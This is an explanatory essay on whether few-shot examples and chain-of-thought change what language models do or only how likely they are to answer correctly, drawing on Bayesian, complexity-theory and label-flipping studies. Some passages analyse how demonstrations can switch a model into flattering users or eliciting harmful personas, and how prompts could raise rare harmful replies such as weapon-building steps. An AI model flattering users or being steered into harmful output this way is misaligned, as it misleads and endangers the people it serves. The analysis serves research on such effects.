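# Whether few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought change what a model does or only how likely it is to answer correctly

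## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought change what the model writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Both can raise accuracy a great deal. They may only make a model more likely to give correct answers that it had already learned to give, or they may also change which answer is most likely, which task the model performs, and how it behaves when values are at stake.

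*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced few-shot prompting with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022), from Google, introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include written reasoning.

### What the techniques add to the text

A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every longer text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "cats are playful". The model has a probability for "cats" given the prompt, another for "are" given the prompt and "cats", and so on to the full stop. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the sentence. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next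 one, so the output depends on both the user's text and what the model has written so far.

Few-shot prompting works on the user's side of that text. Here is a short prompt of this kind, condensed from an illustration by Wei and colleagues:

> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 11 in total. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more.

The first line is a demonstration, meaning one solved example. The second is the real question, and the model's job is to continue it. A chain-of-thought prompt for the same question differs only in the demonstration:

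> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The total is 11.
>
> A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6.

In the original illustration, the model answered 27 when the demonstration contained no reasoning. When the demonstration included reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) describe few-shot prompting formally in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*. Each demonstration pairs an input x with an output y, and the prompt lists several demonstrations followed by a new input with no output. For chain-of-thought, each output y consists of a thought t followed by an answer a, so a model that continues the pattern writes its own thought before its answer. They put the usual number of demonstrations between three and eight, while Brown and colleagues typically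 used 10 to 100, about as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would hold. Chain-of-thought does not require demonstrations, since an instruction to think step by step can also prompt the model to reason. In-context learning is a broader term for any adaptation to material in the prompt that does not change the model's weights.

How much either technique adds depends on what the model would do without it, which depends on its training. Developers train a base model only to predict text. They make an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. They make a reasoning model with still more training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, until it writes long reasoning unprompted. Xiao and Zhu illustrate the difference with a puzzle that asks for John's age, given that he is twice as old as Mary and she will be 10 in three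 years. A base model may answer 20 because it associates "twice" with "10", while a model that first works out Mary's present age gets 14. The 20 is a direct answer, meaning one given immediately, without written reasoning. An experiment on chain-of-thought therefore usually has to prompt a base model to reason, but has to remove the reasoning that a reasoning model would produce by default.

### What "only the probability" could mean

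A prompt can affect a model's output only by changing probabilities, because the weights are fixed and the output is drawn from the probabilities that the weights and the text produce together. A prompt also can't make an impossible text possible. Softmax, the last step of the computation, gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text already has some chance of appearing. Taken literally, the claim that prompting changes "only the probability" of an answer is true of every prompt and therefore uninformative.

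A more precise version of the question must distinguish between kinds of change. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%. If a prompt raises A to 90%, the most likely answer has become more likely, which is *amplification*. If the prompt instead lowers A to 30% and raises B to 70%, the most likely answer has changed, which is *reversal*. *New behaviour* is output that practically never appears in many samples taken without the examples or the reasoning. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so newness is a matter of degree and depends on how many samples are taken. Some shifts fit none of these categories, such as when a correct answer rises from 5% to 30% but is still less likely than a wrong one at 60%.

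These definitions deliberately leave out correctness, because what a model has already learned need not be a correct answer. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 sentence openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For 83% of the occupations, the male words were more likely. When they added "competent" before the occupation, the average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio went from −1.11 to −2.14. If these are natural logarithms, the male words went from about three times as probable as the female ones to about eight and a half times. Adding "incompetent" instead barely changed the average, at −1.15. On average, then, the word "competent" strengthened an association that the model had learned from its training text but that was not a correct answer to anything.

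The claim that prompting draws only on behaviour learned in training needs a separate test from the claim that it moves a model only towards correct behaviour. The first can be true while the second is false, for example if a prompt leads a model to express a prejudice or misconception it learned in training.

The claim about learned behaviour has credible support. Xiao and Zhu describe in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training. They give the example of a model that saw no Inuktitut in training, which will translate it badly under any prompt. But they also write that models can learn from demonstrations how to solve new problems, which is not obviously the same thing. Brown and colleagues had earlier been unsure whether GPT-3 learned tasks "from scratch" from the demonstrations or recognised tasks from its training, and suspected that the answer varied by task.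 They thought translation clearly had to come from training, but unscrambling words or using a made-up word after seeing its definition looked more like fresh learning. Later theorists made the idea of recognition precise by treating it as Bayesian updating over tasks.

### Reasoning as a sum over paths

For chain-of-thought there is a simple identity that shows where a change can enter. Let r stand for a piece of reasoning the model might write, including the empty piece, in which case it answers directly. Then

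p(answer | question) = Σᵣ p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

The chance that a model gives a particular answer is a sum over every piece of reasoning it could write. Each term is the chance that the model writes that reasoning multiplied by the chance that it then gives the answer. A prompt can change the first factor by making some kinds of reasoning more common, or the second by changing what the model concludes from a given piece of reasoning.

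Take a model that is right 80% of the time when it reasons and 10% of the time when it does not. Left to itself, it reasons on 15% of attempts. Its overall accuracy is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.205, or 20.5%. Now a prompt makes it reason on 95% of attempts, and accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765, or 76.5%. If there is a single rival answer, that rival had 79.5% of the probability before and has 23.5% after. The top answer has changed, though neither conditional accuracy has. (The switch comes when the model reasons on about 57% of attempts.)

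Someone who thinks prompting only elicits what is already there can point out that the 80% and the 10% did not change, while a critic can point out that the model now gives a different answer. Both are right, because the prompt made the model more likely to use an approach it already had, and this changed its answer. Much of the apparent disagreement goes away once we specify whether we mean a change in the model's available approaches or a change in its answer.

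The classification also depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose the 79.5% of wrong answers is divided evenly among eight different mistakes, at roughly 10% each. The correct answer, at 20.5%, was then already the most likely one, so the same prompt with the same effect on accuracy counts as amplification. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a prompt amplified an answer that was already the most likely.

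The identity also implies that reasoning can influence an answer through this sum only if it comes first, because a model conditions only on the text it has already written. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA and PaLM, two Google models, on grade-school word problems. When the demonstrations put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. It was also about the same when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no content. These results count against the idea that reasoning in the demonstrations helps only by calling up relevant knowledge, and they indicate that the written steps themselves improved accuracy, at least for these two models on these problems.

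### Greedy decoding, sampling and pass@k

Generating text from a model's probabilities requires a rule for choosing tokens, and that rule affects which kinds of change an experimenter can see.

Greedy decoding outputs the most probable token at each step. It is convenient because the result is the same every time, and Wei and colleagues used it for their main results. It can reveal a reversal, because the answer changes, but not amplification, because the output is the same whether an answer has a probability of 51% or 99%. It can also make a modest shift in the probabilities for the first word look much larger, because that shift can change the whole output. In the example above, a model that reasons on 15% of attempts will typically not reason at all under greedy decoding, because starting to reason is the less likely opening. If that figure rises above one half, the model will typically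 reason every time. Experimenters can cause such a change directly by fixing how the response opens. Greedy decoding also follows only one path of reasoning, so its answer may not be the one with the highest total probability over all paths.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. Sampling many responses and counting the final answers estimates each answer's total probability across reasoning paths, which shows both amplification and reversal. Xiao and Zhu explain that majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer, amounts to summing over the reasoning paths and keeping only the answers.

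Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually take n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n contain no correct one. They then average over problems. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With large k it asks something else, namely whether the correct answer is within the model's reach at all.

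The same prompt can seem very effective at k = 1 and almost useless at k = 20. In the worked example, the prompt raises pass@1 from 20.5% to 76.5%. But 20 independent samples from the unprompted model would include at least one correct answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.795²⁰ ≈ 0.99), so the prompt can barely improve pass@20. A researcher looking at pass@20 would be right to conclude that the model already had the ability, but wrong to conclude that the prompt changed little, since a user normally sees only one answer.

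A high pass@k is also weaker evidence of ability than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing gets at least one of ten tries right 99.9% of the time. Luck plays some part even on word problems with open-ended answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA that ended in the right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Conversely, if an output never appears in a thousand samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3%. If a prompt then produces it half the time, that bound may be low enough to call the behaviour new, but it does not prove that the behaviour was absent without the prompt.

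### Where no answer is simply correct

The cases so far have had a right answer, but many cases that matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values and goals, do not. A model may have to decide whether to help with a doubtful request, admit a mistake, or share a payoff with another player in a game. Suppose it declines some request 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time once the prompt contains a few examples of compliance. Accuracy does not apply here because there is no correct answer, so the shift in probability is itself a change in the model's conduct toward the people who make that request.

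Rare behaviour also matters more in this setting. In arithmetic, an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand can be ignored. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model that, without careful alignment, may respond to a question about building a weapon by listing the key steps. If a change of prompt raised the probability of such a response from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, a million requests would produce about 10,000 harmful replies instead of about 100. Refusal would still be the most likely response, so this would not count as a reversal, and a test that used greedy decoding would very probably miss it.

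## What theory says examples and written steps can change

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from its demonstrations or recognised a task it had learned in training. Theorists have since worked out that recognition alone can reverse a model's answers and behaviour. Written reasoning needs a separate theory because each token a model writes starts a new round of computation that can build on the previous one.

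### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

A model's training text comes from people doing many different things, such as translating, adding up bills or flattering a customer. The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats each of these as a task, meaning a probability distribution over texts. Training leaves the model with a prior, which is a probability for each task before any prompt. The prompt is evidence about which task is under way, and the model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

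p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, task) × p(task | prompt)

With two rival tasks, A and B, each demonstration multiplies the odds of A against B by the probability of that demonstration under A divided by its probability under B.

Suppose a model normally agrees with users' dubious opinions a quarter of the time, but its training text also included flatterers, who always agree. Before any demonstrations, the odds that it will imitate a flatterer rather than behave normally are 1 to 1,000. Each demonstration shows a reply that agrees with a dubious opinion. A flatterer is four times as likely to give such a reply, so each demonstration multiplies the odds by four. Five demonstrations multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes them about even, at 1,024 to 1,000.

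| Demonstrations | Weight on flattery | Chance that the next reply agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 51% | 63% |
| 6 | 80% | 85% |
| 8 | 98% | 99% |

The model goes from disagreeing three times in four to agreeing more than half the time. This reversal comes only from reweighting the two behaviours. Neither behaviour has changed, and the model has learned nothing about the opinions. The calculation has no term for correctness, so demonstrations of wrong answers should shift the odds just as demonstrations of right ones do. Experiments with flipped labels test this prediction on real models.

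Reweighting can even produce behaviour that looks new. If flattery started at odds of one to a billion, a million samples without demonstrations would almost certainly contain none. But 15 demonstrations that each multiplied the odds by four would make it the likelier behaviour, because 4¹⁵ is slightly more than a billion. The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically as the initial behaviour gets rarer.

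Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to real models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. They gave it up to 128 demonstrations in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions about itself as a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other personas would. The probability of answers that matched the persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as in the table. They could also move the steep part by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which had the same effect as changing the prior. For strengths of that intervention not used in the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

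In the real models, evidence accumulated less than proportionally, contrary to the assumption in the flattery example, so the tenth demonstration counted for less than the first. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of demonstrations, for example, the switch that took five would take 25. Bigelow and colleagues had also picked behaviours that they expected 128 or fewer examples to bring out almost completely. Their fit is therefore good evidence about how such behaviours switch on, but it doesn't show which behaviours examples fail to bring out.

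### Coins, and what a prompt can reach

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training should push a language model towards Bayes' rule even though nobody programs the rule into it. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. When the text comes from a mixture of tasks, the predictor with the lowest expected penalty is exactly the Bayesian average over those tasks. A network with enough capacity and training should therefore come close to that average.

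Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with small networks whose predictions they could compare with the exact mathematics. The networks, a transformer and an older recurrent network, learned to predict sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best possible predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which says that after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After one head in six flips, for example, that probability is 2/8, or 25%.

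Genewein and colleagues then asked which other predictors a prompt could turn these networks into. Their first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. They show that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, a suitable prompt always exists if the target is a single task with *support* in pretraining, meaning a prior probability above zero. The prompt only has to be long enough, and typical enough of that task, to concentrate the probability on it. After 100 flips with 20 heads, for example, Laplace's rule would give a 21/102, or 20.6%, chance of heads.

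Short prompts of ordinary tokens did worse. An exhaustive search found no sequence of six flips that made the networks optimal, which makes sense because six flips leave a lot of uncertainty about the coin. A *soft prompt* of the same length succeeded. It replaces tokens with numerical vectors found by an optimiser, so no user could type it. The Bayesian account does not really cover soft prompts, which can even make an untrained transformer predict fairly well.

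The second target is a mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance. A hidden toss picks one coin, which then produces every flip in the sequence. The ideal predictor starts at a 50% chance of heads. After three heads, the odds that the 0.8 coin was chosen are 64 to 1, and the predicted chance of another head is 79%. No preceding sequence of flips can make the pretrained network predict this way. Ten heads and ten tails would also put its prediction at 50%, but because they are evidence for a fair coin, three more heads would raise it only to 56%. Soft prompts improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum, even at a length of 25. Several methods that changed the networks' weights did reach it.

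A first limit on prompting is therefore that examples may be unable to produce a chosen mixture of tasks, even when every task in it has support. A language model's prior is less evenly spread than the prior in the coin example, so the coin result may not carry over exactly. The flattery example still shows the difficulty. Five demonstrations happen to split the model almost evenly between two behaviours, but a sixth moves the split to 80–20, and further ones soon settle the model on one behaviour.

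### What would count as a new task

Genewein and colleagues' other limit applies to tasks that are "substantially" novel, meaning that they call for behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. Such a task has a prior probability of zero, and demonstrations can't raise it because they only multiply the prior. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not substantially novel, because the networks had learned to predict coins of any bias.

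Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, had reached a similar view with a different argument. They adapted a standard definition of learning, which requires a learner to be approximately correct, with high probability, after a reasonable number of examples. They then proved that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can meet this definition from demonstrations alone, and that the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. In the proof, the prompt only reweights the prior over tasks. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it."

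The proof assumes that every task it considers has at least a minimum prior probability, that the tasks are distinguishable, and that successive demonstrations are nearly independent once the task is fixed, which allows their likelihood ratios to multiply. Under these assumptions, identifying the task is enough. But because the theorem gives every task a positive prior from the start, it can't show that real models are unable to learn a task from nothing.

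The distinction is hard to apply to a frontier model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text, and whether a task counts as new depends on how narrowly it is described. Suppose a user labels happy reviews "teal" and sad ones "ochre", and the model does the same. That exact pairing may appear nowhere in the training data, but the broader task of working out an arbitrary code from examples and applying it appears in puzzles, glossaries and program documentation. Genewein and colleagues add that models capable of sophisticated algorithmic prediction make the distinction even less clear. If every success counts as proof that the task had support in training, no result could count against the claim that prompting only selects what training supplied.

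Small models avoid this problem because the experimenter knows exactly what they trained on. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear rules. Each rule multiplies ten input numbers by ten hidden weights and adds the results, so a rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on rules from the training region. Above that, they did about equally well on every rule, including ones that pointed almost exactly opposite to the centre of the training region.

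An ideal Bayesian predictor could not have done this, because its prior is zero outside the training region and so its best estimate always lies inside. The transformers did better than it on the unfamiliar rules because training had not made them ideal Bayesian predictors.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation based on kernel regression, a simpler kind of learner whose course of learning they could work out mathematically. With little data, it learned the average of its training tasks. With more, it learned a general method that also worked on unseen tasks. With more still, it memorised the training tasks and got worse at unseen ones. Experiments with transformers fitted the same pattern. On this view, the ability to pick up a new task from examples is a stage on the way to memorisation. *In-Context Learning Strategies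 Emerge Rationally* (2025) keeps the Bayesian vocabulary and describes trained models as moving between two predictors, one with a prior over only the tasks seen in training and the other with a prior over the whole distribution from which those tasks came.

So the theory supports the claim that examples select a task, as long as the selection is not limited to tasks the model memorised. Training can give a model a general method that covers tasks it never saw, and the examples then determine which of those tasks it performs. The examples cannot supply a method if training left the model with none that would work.

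### One prompt for many questions

The Bayesian results describe an idealised predictor, whereas Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the transformer architecture directly in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. A hard prompt is one made of ordinary tokens. In their setting, the same prompt precedes every question in a set, and it succeeds if the transformer then assigns high probability to the specified answer to each question. Their results depend on the length of the prompt relative to the length of the answers.

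For any given transformer, a short prompt, meaning one whose length grows more slowly than the answer's, changes the average log-probability per token by an arbitrarily small amount once the answer is long enough. This is because the prompt becomes a smaller and smaller part of the text on which each new token depends. There are also some answers that no short prompt can make probable, because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers and each prompt can make only a few answers probable.

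The theorem is less limiting than it sounds, because an average over a long answer can hide a large change in the probability of the whole answer. If a prompt raises the log-probability by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, the total increase is 10, and the complete answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely. The theorem is also compatible with a brief instruction that changes only how an answer opens. The counting argument concerns arbitrary strings of tokens, almost none of which are answers anyone would want.

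Very long prompts also fail because the question has too little effect on the answer. If the prompt is long enough relative to the answer, a transformer will give the same answer with nearly the same probability to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. If 90 such questions have 90 different answers, the transformer's average chance of answering correctly can be little better than 1 in 90.

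Prompts proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems. But Yu and colleagues prove this only for transformers and tasks they built for the proof, and they say it does not hold for all transformers.

They add a small test on 90 problems from recent years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Without a prompt, four models solved 12, 19, 30 and 59 of the problems at the first attempt. Asking for a strict step-by-step proof left all four numbers unchanged, although the first error tended to come later in the answer. Prompts about a tenth as long as the solution raised the numbers to 42, 72, 75 and 84. But each of these prompts was a compressed solution to its problem, so the models were working from hints, and the result is little evidence about the effect of length itself. A long prompt containing all 90 hints did worse than the single hint, as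 the theory would suggest, but the models still solved 30, 61, 59 and 77 problems, far more than with no prompt, so the question still strongly affected the answers at practical prompt lengths.

The theorems roughly describe the situation of a developer who puts the same instructions or demonstrations in front of every request, but not that of a user who tailors the prompt to each question. The lengths at which the theorems begin to apply depend on the transformer and could be enormous. Yu and colleagues proved a more widely applicable result, that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Failing to find a good prompt is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

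### Why a direct answer contains a bounded amount of serial work

All these results concern text the model receives before it starts to answer. Text that the model writes itself can have a different effect because of how a transformer computes.

A transformer produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, drawing on information from earlier positions. A layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can run in sequence, each depending on the one before, and a longer question only adds more parallel work.

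Complexity theorists model this with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), defines the class TC⁰ as the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each of which may take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits can multiply and divide long numbers. The survey collects results showing that transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of their arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision stays constant, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates.

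One problem that seems to be beyond a fixed number of layers is working out where five cups in a row end up after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. You could follow the instructions in order. You could also work in parallel, combining the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and about 20 for a million. With either method, the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

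*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this task, the composition of permutations, as a central example. It relies on Barrington's 1986 theorem that a constant-depth method for composing permutations of five objects would give a constant-depth method for every problem in NC¹, the class that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can answer such questions directly for lists of every length. The problem is hard because the order of the permutations matters. The numbers in a long list can be added in any order, and constant depth is enough to find the remainder when their sum is divided by 7.

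Written steps remove the difficulty. The model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, so to write the next line it only has to read the last one and apply one more instruction, which a few layers can do. Writing a token feeds a result from the last layer back into the first, so the model can use all its layers again to work on it.

### How the number of steps matters

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's expressive power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' tighter results for logarithmic length. In the table, n is the input length.

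| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every task that a machine with finitely many states can do, including the cups; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| A polynomial number | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A chain of logarithmic length adds no computational power because there are too few possible chains. For an input of length n, a model that chooses between two symbols at each of log₂ n steps can write only n different chains. A constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one that matches what the transformer would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem on which so few steps would help.

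The proofs of the positive results use simulation. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes. Li and colleagues show how it can compute one gate of a circuit per token, so T tokens are enough to simulate any circuit of T gates. Because their circuits can differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next, a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve a class of problems slightly larger than P.

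Much of the contrast between the rows depends on conjectures. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC⁰ = P has not been ruled out. If the two were equal, polynomially many written steps would add nothing to what a direct answer can compute in principle, though hardly any complexity theorist expects this. The contrast needs no conjecture for transformers with constant precision. Their direct answers can compute only functions in AC⁰, which provably excludes telling whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With written steps, the model can do this easily by keeping a running tally.

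Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what transformers can do also idealise the architecture. The proofs use a form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores all others, and a non-standard way of normalising the numbers between layers. Their proofs of the upper limits on what transformers can do do not need these changes.

### Extra tokens without content

Written steps give the model both intermediate results to read and more positions at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated these two effects by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. They trained a small four-layer transformer to decide whether any three digit tuples in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. A list of 12 tuples contains 220 triples. The transformer reached 100% accuracy when dots stood between the list and the answer,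 and failed without them. On a second task, which required matching pairs after decoding the input, it reached 94% with dots.

The dots carry no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another set of activations to compute with. The network can store the sum of one pair of tuples at each dot's position, and the next layer can check whether a third tuple completes it. Twelve tuples form only 66 pairs, which the network can process all at once.

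Dots help in a different way from written steps. They are known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel, which makes the computation wider but not deeper. A polynomial number of dots only makes the input polynomially longer, so the transformer stays inside TC⁰, and dots should not help with a long enough list of cup instructions. London and Kanade (2025), cited in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), have since proved that such pause tokens strictly increase what a constant-depth transformer can express.

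The argument about depth also applies to demonstrations. They are text that exists before the model begins to write, so a direct answer that follows any reasonable number of them still comes from a constant-depth computation. Demonstrations can show the model that the task is to track cups, but they cannot give a direct answer the extra rounds that a long list requires. Demonstrations that include reasoning can help indirectly, by leading the model to write its own steps.

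### What a possibility proof leaves open

The theorems in the table prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Pfau and colleagues got their transformer to use the dots only by training it on a mixture that also included worked solutions that split the problem into parts the network could handle in parallel. Worked solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones were not enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of 2023, gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary question-answering and mathematics tests. Wei and colleagues had found much the same with dots on word problems.

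The evidence that training can find the solution is better for written steps. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the permutation task. The transformers solved it with steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is what guessing one of five numbers would give. Because training with steps also supplies more information about the right answer, they ran a control that used the intermediate results as training targets but never let the network read them back. The control did much worse, which suggests that reading the results back caused the improvement. But each of these networks was trained on a single task with steps the researchers had designed, whereas a language model has to come up with useful steps by itself.

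The limits on direct answers concern lists of unbounded length, and real questions are finite. If a model with 60 layers used two of them for each round of pairwise combination, it could do 30 rounds, enough for about a billion instructions. Models that fail on a list of 50 therefore fail because training did not produce this parallel method, which is harder to find than the step-by-step one, and not because of the theorem.

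The theorems also can't explain why chain-of-thought helps with the cafeteria's apples, because two operations on small numbers fit easily inside a single pass. When reasoning improves answers to such questions, a more likely explanation is that the training text contained many examples of each small step but few that went straight from question to answer. In that case, chain-of-thought is closer to selection than to added computing power.

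Where the limit does apply, the change that reasoning brings is hard to describe as only a rise in probability, and pass@k is a poor way to detect it. Five cups can be arranged in only 120 orders, so 500 direct answers would include the right one about 98% of the time even if the model guessed at random. Written steps give the model a reliable way to get from the question to the right order. The model may have learned each step in training, so the claim that prompting draws only on learned behaviour can still hold for the individual steps. Researchers have to measure whether a trained model needed its steps for a given question, and they can sometimes read the answer from its activations before it has written any reasoning.

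## Experiments that alter the examples in the prompt

Wies and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, demonstrations help a model by identifying the task. Experimenters have tested this on real language models by putting wrong answers in the demonstrations. If demonstrations only identify a task the model can already do, wrong answers should do little harm, because the prompt still shows what kind of task it is. If the model instead learns from the demonstrations which outputs go with which inputs, the wrong answers should cause it to make errors.

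### One review with four sets of labels

A prompt might contain a few dozen film reviews, such as "I loved every minute" and "A dull mess", each followed by one of two labels. The model then has to label a new review, "A warm and funny film." An experimenter can label the example reviews correctly, label them at random, swap the two labels, or replace the labels with words that have nothing to do with films.

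| Labels | "I loved every minute" | "A dull mess" | New review, if the model only recognises the task | New review, if it learns the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | positive | no preference |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | no preference | foo |

Both hypotheses predict the same answer when the labels are correct, so ordinary accuracy scores can't distinguish between them. Flipped labels distinguish between them best, because the hypotheses then predict opposite answers. With meaningless labels, the model's knowledge of the words "positive" and "negative" can't interfere, so the experiment tests only whether the model can learn a mapping from the examples.

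A model could do some of both. On the Bayesian account, "sentiment with the labels swapped" is a task with a low prior probability, and enough demonstrations should make it the most probable one. Evidence that a model follows flipped labels therefore refutes only a narrow version of the recognition hypothesis, in which the model finds the familiar task and applies its usual labels whatever the demonstrations contain.

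### Random labels did little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found strong support for that narrow version. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on as many as 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Demonstrations with correct labels generally improved performance a great deal. Replacing those labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

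Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs in the demonstrations with random sentences from unrelated text, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. The demonstrations seemed mainly to show the kind of input text and the allowed answers, while the model relied on its training for the rest.

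Random labels are a weak test, though. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the demonstrations neither support nor contradict the usual meaning of "positive" and "negative". Even a model that learned perfectly from them would have no basis for changing how it uses those labels.

Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations, but wrong answers to such questions need not follow any rule that a model could learn. Wrong labels in classification tasks more often follow such a rule. On those tasks, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

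The result has not held for all small models either. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) repeated the procedure with newer models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. On tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, performance varied considerably with the share of correct labels. When a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations lowered performance.

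### Flipped labels made large models answer wrongly

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the demonstration labels in six of their seven datasets, leaving out one that had six classes. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and each dataset supplied 100 test questions. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so a model that normally got 90% right would score 10% if it followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly.

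The accuracy of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell from 90.3% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels to 22.5% when the labels were flipped. The flipped labels must therefore have changed a right answer to a wrong one on at least 67.8% of the questions, which refutes the claim that examples only make correct answers more likely.

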